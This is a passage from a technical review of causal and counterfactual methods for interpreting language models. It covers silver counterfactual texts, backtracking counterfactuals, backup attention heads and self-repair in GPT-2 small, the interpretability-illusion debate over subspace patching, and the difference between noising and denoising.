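| Violence: gender | 1.31 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 1.27 |
| Violence: age | 1.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| Violence: department | 1.31 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| CV: race | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| CV: gender | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| CV: age | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
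| CV: education | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 1.36 |

Toker and colleagues suggest that developers deliberately reduced Llama's and GPT-4o's sensitivity to demographic concepts after the main training, because both models have low figures for those concepts. The numbers only weakly support this. On the violence data, Llama responds equally little to every concept, including the department, and GPT-4o responds to race more strongly than the true effect. Neither model had seen training examples from these invented worlds, so neither could have learned, for example, that older nurses face less violence there.

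In the CVs, gender affects an applicant's quality only through education and what follows from it, and the altered statements include those changes. GPT-4o's response to gender is a little over half of the true effect, and its response to education is exactly half, so the low figure for gender may reflect how little weight the model gives to education. One would have to measure the direct effect of gender to find out whether the model ignores gender itself.

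### Why the writer runs at temperature 0

In an appendix, Toker and colleagues explain that they did not sample GPT-4o's words at random because they could not record the random draws or keep them the same. Sampling from two prompts that differ in one concept often gives unrelated stories. A difference in the verdicts might then be due to the story rather than the concept.

One alternative they mention is to reuse the sampler's noise, with the methods of Chatzi and colleagues or Ravfogel and colleagues. The other is to generate many altered texts and average the verdicts, and here the average in the formula for the individual effect matters. Suppose a statement is unusually well phrased and gets a score of 0.5, while other statements by the same applicant would average 0.4. A concept with no effect would then appear to have an effect of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, because the calculation compares one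 unusually good text with an average of ordinary ones. Averaging over many versions of the original as well would remove this bias, but the result would describe the applicant's typical statement rather than the one she sent.

Greedy decoding avoids the problem if GPT-4o always writes the same text for the same prompt. Larsen's results at temperature 0 suggest that it may not always do so.

### Artificial texts and an invented graph

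Toker and colleagues call their counterfactuals "silver" rather than gold because the process behind them is artificial. Thirteen people checked samples of the texts. They rated the pairs 4.4 out of 5 for how plausibly the same person could have written both in parallel worlds, and they could find or infer 94% of the concept values. For the CVs they could find or infer only 85%, so some changes to an applicant may be missing from the text.

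In one published pair of texts, an applicant's socioeconomic status changes from low to medium while her other listed concepts stay the same. In the original, she has persevered despite her background. In the new version, she has also "embraced opportunities to lead teams", although the causal graph has no variable for leadership. Within this process, the new sentence is a real effect of the change in status, because GPT-4o wrote it in response to the new value. But it reflects GPT-4o's associations, and a human applicant from a slightly richer family might not have written anything like it.

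The graphs are simplifications too. One comes from a study of nurses in Minnesota, and published statistics inspired the other two, but Toker and colleagues chose the equations. In the CV data, race is a number from 0 to 3, and each step adds the same 0.4 to the education total. The researchers argue that this does no harm, because they want to know whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour, and a model can respond to invented applicants as well as to real ones.

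That is a good defence of the individual comparisons, because the difference between the model's verdicts on these two statements is a fact about the model. The ranking of explanation methods is less secure, because it may depend on the process that produced the texts. Matching works well when the available texts include one by someone who differs in the right way and in little else. Here every relevant circumstance is a labelled variable, except the persona and template, which the researchers assigned at random. Real writers differ in ways that nobody has labelled, and some of those differences correlate with the concept.

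A graph of the writers' world is also easily mistaken for a graph of the model's reasoning. In *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026) try to draw graphs of the model's reasoning, partly with the disease posts from *LIBERTy*. Their graphs run from the text to the concepts the model perceives in it, and from those concepts to the prediction. In such a graph, an arrow from light sensitivity to headache would mean that the model's reading of light sensitivity influences its reading of headache. In the graph that produced the posts, the same arrow means that patients who are sensitive to light get worse headaches. To collect enough data, they have the model rewrite each post repeatedly, changing one concept at a time, and accept a rewrite only if at most one or two other concepts shift. These rewrites are edits, like the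 restaurant reviews, and don't show what the patient would have written.

### Changing the past instead of the laws

Even with a complete causal model, "had the concept been different" can mean two things. Pearl's method replaces the equation for the concept and keeps the outside factors. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) formalises the opposite choice, which keeps all the equations and changes the outside factors just enough to make the concept different. It is called backtracking because it traces the difference back to earlier conditions.

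They use a firing squad to illustrate the difference between Pearl's reading of a counterfactual and the backtracking reading. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. The question is whether the prisoner would have died if the first rifleman had not shot. On Pearl's reading, the order and the signal still happen, so the second rifleman shoots and the prisoner dies. On the backtracking reading, the first rifleman always obeys, so he would have held his fire only if there had been no signal, and therefore no order. The second rifleman would not have shot either, and the prisoner would be alive.

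The disease posts allow the same comparison. Suppose a patient with migraine reports mild sensitivity to light, and all the noise terms in Toker and colleagues' equations are zero. What would she have reported had she not been sensitive to light?

| | Actual | Pearl's reading | Backtracking to influenza | Backtracking to sinusitis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Migraine | Migraine | Influenza | Sinusitis |
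| Light sensitivity | Mild | None | None | None |
| Dizziness | Mild | Mild | None | None |
| Headache | Mild | Mild | None | Mild |
| Fever and weakness | None | None | Mild | None |
| Congestion and facial pain | None | None | None | Mild |

A diagnostic model would receive three quite different posts. Backtracking could also keep the disease unchanged and lower the noise in the equation for light sensitivity, which would produce the same post as Pearl's interpretation.

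To choose among these possibilities, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a new ingredient, a probability P_B(U* | U) for each set of altered outside factors U* given the actual ones U. It normally favours small changes. Their numerical example has three equations, X = U_X, Y = X + U_Y and Z = X + Y + U_Z, and the observed values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2. If Y had been 3, Pearl's method gives Z = 3. With backtracking, Z is 3 if the whole change comes from U_Y, 4 if it comes from U_X, and 3.5 if they share it equally. When P_B is a bell curve around the actual values, the expected answer is

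Z = 3 + r / (1 + r)

where r is the variance that P_B allows for U_X divided by the variance it allows for U_Y. The answer therefore depends on a judgement about which circumstances could more easily have been otherwise, and the data do not supply it.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues present backtracking as a complement to Pearl's method. They cite psychological experiments in which people tended to backtrack when asked what would have caused the altered situation, but mostly did not when asked about its effects. Backtracking suits a doctor who asks what else would have been different in a patient without light sensitivity, because she is reasoning about causes. It is much less suited to a claim about how the symptom itself affects the model's verdict, because the verdict may change due to the fever instead.

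Backtracking can also give strange answers about causes. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) considers a standard example in which two children throw rocks at a bottle and the first child's rock breaks it. If the nearest world without the second child's throw is one where neither child throws, the bottle survives there, so the second throw counts as a cause of the breakage even though that rock never touched the bottle. And if X and Y always take the same values together, backtracking gives the same answers whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or a third factor causes both.

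Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that backtracking may help in studies of fairness, since some researchers doubt that race and gender are causes or that intervening on them is meaningful. For the woman with the bachelor's degree, it would change little, because gender has no causes in the CV graph except its own outside factor. The smallest backtracking change alters only that factor and leads to the same master's degree, extra experience and statement as an intervention would. The two readings differ for concepts such as education, where backtracking from a different value might lead to an older applicant or a man.

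## Why a correct counterfactual can still mislead about reliance

The answer to a counterfactual can be poor evidence of reliance even when nobody disputes what the counterfactual means and a rerun answers it exactly. Suppose an output is y = h₁ OR h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are hidden units, and both units are 1 on some run. Setting h₁ to 0 leaves y at 1, and so does setting h₂ to 0. Both counterfactuals are correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that the output relied on neither unit, because setting both to 0 makes y 0.

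The opposite mistake is possible too. A researcher can change the output by altering something that the model doesn't normally use.

### Causes that hide one another

In the OR case, which philosophers call overdetermination, two causes are each enough for the effect. Mueller distinguishes this from preemption, in which one cause acts first and prevents the other from acting. A researcher who already knows the active component can find a preempted one by removing the active one and testing again. Overdetermination is harder to investigate because neither cause stands out as the one to remove first. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet documented strict overdetermination in a large language model. Redundant parts of a network usually add to one another's effects, so each makes a measurable, though possibly small, difference.

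The best-known case of backup components comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences where one of two people gives the other something. If Mary and John go to a shop and John hands a drink to somebody, the missing name should be "Mary". Their measure of success, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", averaged 3.56 over many such sentences. Three of the model's 144 attention heads, called "name movers", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' activations with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

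With the name movers disabled, they then searched for heads that directly affected the output, and called the top eight "backup name movers". Four of these closely resembled the originals. The team guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors spare capacity. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that disabling one attention layer caused another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout. Researchers now call this self-repair.

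In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the name movers again. Removing all three lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

It is tempting to picture the backups as asleep until something wakes them. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue against this picture. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried over half of the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons with a dose λ, which is 1 on an ordinary run, 0 with no signal, and −1 with the signal of the opposite verdict. A later unit's contribution to the verdict was close to a straight line:

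E(λ) = own + γλ

If own = 1 and γ = −3, the unit contributes −2 on an ordinary run and +1 when the signal is gone. The unit responds to the signal in the same way throughout, even though the change in its contribution looks like compensation for the lost signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with negative γ a counterweight. Of the 81 units they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. They could also test ten heads in the GPT-2 circuit, of which seven fitted the law, and all seven were counterweights.

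The main experiment covers a single task and only units that promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, also found that the name "backup" fits some of the GPT-2 heads badly. Three of the four backups that resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Another backup's effect does rise, from 0.05 to 0.31, when the name movers are absent. Part of the "repair" comes from a head that normally pushes against the right name, whose effect changes from −1.25 to +0.27 without the name movers.

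On either account, the 5% correctly describes what the model would have done without the name movers. But it is a bad estimate of how much they contribute on an ordinary run, because it also includes every other head's response to their absence.

Not every circuit has a strong backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed a circuit for the concept of animacy from each of four models and repeated the search that had found it. The second search found nothing of comparable strength, although a different search might have. Redundancy can also change during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracked two attention heads that help a model of 14 million parameters interpret ambiguous words. Partway through training, removing both heads did much more damage than removing either one, but by the end, removing one did nearly as much damage as removing both.

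### Effects through a pathway the model does not use

Even a patch that changes the output exactly as predicted may do so through an unusual pathway. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that this is a particular danger when researchers patch only one direction in an activation. The problem arises when that direction combines two others. The disconnected direction differs between the two prompts but does not affect later parts of the model. The dormant direction could change the output but has the same value on both prompts. Patching along their sum can change the output even though patching along either one alone does not. The difference in the disconnected direction determines how far the patch moves the activation, and that movement is partly along the dormant direction.

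Their worked case is a network with three hidden units that copies its input:

h = (x, 0, x),  y = 0·h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃ = x

Patching along a unit vector v replaces h with h + (v·h_source − v·h)v. The table shows patches from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

| Direction patched | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ (disconnected) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ (dormant) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
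| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ equally | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last two patches have the same effect on the output. On ordinary runs, however, h₂ is always 0 and the input reaches the output only through h₃.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, in the neurons of a layer that Wang and colleagues had not found important. The layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation are disconnected, meaning they don't affect the output. Using distributed alignment search, they found a direction that seemed to encode which name came first. Patching it between sentences with the names in opposite orders reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. Removing the disconnected part of the direction should not matter if the direction carries the information, but it shrank the reduction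 to 13.5%. A direction they found in the residual stream passed the same test, with reductions of 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test can reject good directions. In the three-unit network, they split the h₃ direction into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the one direction that really carries the input fails the test.

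This calculation depends on scale. The good direction's remainder is shorter than 1, and stretching it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, gives an output of 5 again. But the suspect direction's remainder also gives 5 when stretched to length 1. Without stretching, it gives 2.6, which is better than the good direction's 1.8. The test therefore fails to identify the right direction in this network at either scale. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here, because rotating the axes gives the suspect direction the role of h₃. They say that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix different components.

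Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The patch made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they think shows a failure to find any structure. A logit difference can halve without affecting behaviour, as when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal like this, so a component that halves the logit difference is important even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

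The most persuasive evidence is the contrast between transplanting the direction and transplanting the whole layer. If transplanting the whole layer doesn't push the model towards the other name, then on balance the model doesn't get the order of the names from that layer. Makelov and colleagues mention that the layer could contain two parts that carry the order and cancel out, but they consider this unlikely to be common. Wu and colleagues would call a hidden pathway a discovery about the network rather than an illusion. That seems fair, but the discovery concerns what the network can do when somebody intervenes, so it doesn't establish that the network normally relies on the pathway.

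### Chains of dependence

Circuits raise a further problem because researchers often assemble them one link at a time. Mueller illustrates it with a story from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker survives. Let B be 1 if the boulder rolls, D be 1 if the hiker ducks, and S be 1 if the hiker survives:

D = B,  S = 1 − B(1 − D)

A hiker sees a boulder coming, ducks, and survives. Without the boulder, the hiker would not have ducked, so ducking depends on the boulder. If the hiker had not ducked when the boulder came, the hiker would have died, so survival depends on ducking. But survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker also survives without it (B = 0). Counterfactual dependence is therefore not transitive. It fails to carry through here because the boulder both creates the danger and prompts the hiker to duck.

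The same thing happens in a network when a component affects the output by two routes that cancel out. So showing that A affects B and that B affects the output doesn't establish that A affects the output. It would if B were a bottleneck, meaning that every path from A to the output passes through B, and if A could bring B to any possible value. Then some change in B would alter the output, A could produce that change, and no other route could undo it. Mueller thinks single neurons and heads will rarely meet these conditions, because so many paths bypass them.

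Wang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by measuring each link's effect on the final logit difference, even for heads several steps away from the output. But this method can miss what affects a feature within the circuit. Mueller examined a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. The circuit contained a feature for "the next item" in the fourth layer with no incoming links. When he searched for what affected that feature, rather than the output, he found features for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, then for increasing sequences. He also found a feature for a citation format, which probably has more to do with the texts in the sample than with counting. He recommends keeping some local links, but reading each one as a claim only about the two components it joins.

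### Necessity, sufficiency and uniqueness

Much of the confusion about missed causes comes from treating three different claims as one. In one run on input x₀, say, a component has the value s and the output is y.

- The value s was necessary for y, relative to a replacement s′, if Y_s′(x₀) ≠ y.
- The value s is sufficient for y, relative to another run on input x₁ that gave a different output, if Y_s(x₁) = y.
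- A component is the unique mechanism, within some class of candidates, if no other candidate would do the job.

Over a population of runs, the first becomes the probability of necessity from the refusal example, and the second becomes the probability of sufficiency, P(Y_s = y | S = s′, Y ≠ y), where S now stands for the component. With patching and greedy decoding, a researcher can calculate both by counting runs instead of only bounding them.

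Noising puts a corrupted value into a clean run to test whether a component is necessary, and denoising puts a clean value into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, labels its two modes this way. The results of both tests depend on how the components combine. In the table, both units are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

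| How the units combine | Noising one unit | Denoising one unit |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ OR h₂ | Output stays at 1 | Output goes from 0 to 1 |
| h₁ AND h₂ | Output goes from 1 to 0 | Output stays at 0 |
| h₁ + h₂ | Output goes from 2 to 1 | Output goes from 0 to 1 |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves the general result that noising can't recover a complete OR gate and denoising can't recover a complete AND gate. Most automatic methods for finding circuits use noising, so they tend to miss redundant components.

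Whether a patch tests necessity or sufficiency depends on its direction, not on whether the claim is interventional or counterfactual. Either can be a claim about one run or about an average, and noising on a single prompt can show necessity for that run. Joshi and colleagues put necessity on the counterfactual rung and say that patching shows only sufficiency. But by "sufficient" they mean that the intervention is enough to shift the output on average, which is much weaker than being enough to produce the behaviour. They also recommend noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency, which comes close to distinguishing the two by the direction of the patch.

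Uniqueness is a separate matter from sufficiency and necessity. In the OR case, each unit is sufficient, but neither is necessary or unique. In the AND case, each unit is necessary, but it would be odd to call either one "the" mechanism.

### Holding the backups still

Some philosophers and computer scientists have looked for a definition of causation that correctly identifies causes when there is a backup. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed an influential definition in 2005 of what they call actual causation. Roughly, a component caused an output on some run if changing the component would change the output while certain other variables are held at chosen values. To limit the choice of values, the definition requires that holding the other variables at them preserves the output when the component keeps its actual value. The cause must also contain nothing superfluous.

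For preemption, we hold the backup at its value from the actual run, when it was doing little. Removing the primary component then changes the output, so the primary counts as a cause. In the OR case, holding h₂ at 0 makes the output depend on h₁, so h₁ counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, so does h₂. A later version by Halpern allows the other variables to be held only at their actual values. In that version, neither unit is a cause by itself, and the cause is the pair.

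Gong and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind, though they didn't call it that. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28 when the backups were free to respond. Freezing the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model lowered it by another 0.57. The total drop of about 0.85 is a third of the original 2.57, a more believable estimate of the name movers' contribution to the answer than 5 or 11%.

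This approach requires someone to choose what to hold fixed, and for one head in GPT-2 small there are 2¹⁴³ possible sets of other heads, even before choosing their values. The chosen combination may also be one that no prompt would produce. For example, if the name movers are removed while the backups keep the activations they had before the removal, the later layers receive an unnatural input that might affect the output through a normally dormant pathway. The result also depends on whether the variables are heads, neurons or directions, and, as the OR case shows, on which version of the definition is used. Because the definition gives only a yes or no for one run, a component whose small contribution was just enough to change the output counts as much as one that contributed nearly all of the effect.

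### Testing components together and in both directions

A more direct remedy is to remove components jointly. Gong and colleagues proved that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component on any measure that examines components one at a time in the intact model. Their method measures how much each head's effect grows after the name movers are removed. It picked out the eight known backups with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but gave a score of about 0.40, so the backups are specific to the name movers.

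However, the researcher must already know which components to remove, so the method doesn't help when two causes hide each other from the start. It also worked less well outside this circuit. Its ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only about 0.12.

Wang and colleagues used joint removal to check whether their circuit of 26 heads was complete. The circuit alone achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference. If it contained everything relevant, removing any subset of its heads should have affected the circuit and the full model about equally. This held for random subsets and for whole classes of heads, such as the name movers. But when they searched for subsets that would violate it, they found some whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the full model 3.09 apart, which is 87% of the original logit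 difference.

Removing a large set of heads can have a smaller effect than removing only some of them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Removing the circuit alone also had the larger effect on 860 of 1,000 individual prompts. The heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is present but subtract 1.08 when it is removed, so no single number measures their contribution.

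Mueller recommends patching in both directions, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how much the results can differ. Restoring the strongest name mover in a corrupted run (denoising) raised the logit difference by 2.58, while corrupting it in a clean run (noising) lowered it by only 0.29. Denoising can underrate heads that are useful only when other heads are active. Nine such heads help the model detect which name occurs twice. All nine were among the top 26 by noising, but only one was by denoising.

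The results also depend on the choice of corrupted prompt. These come from prompts with three unrelated names, which remove the repetition. When the researchers only swapped the two names, none of the circuit's four induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, ranked in the top 26 under noising, though one had ranked second with the unrelated names. Whether a component counts as necessary therefore always depends on what replaces its activation.

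Patching in both directions can still miss every unit that matters. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three units are 1. If all three are 1, corrupting any one of them changes nothing, and if all three are 0, restoring any one changes nothing. The units' effect appears only when researchers change at least two at once. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three, and testing them all is just about feasible. For a modern model, or for neurons instead of heads, researchers have to choose in advance which combinations to test, so a finding of no effect applies only to those combinations.
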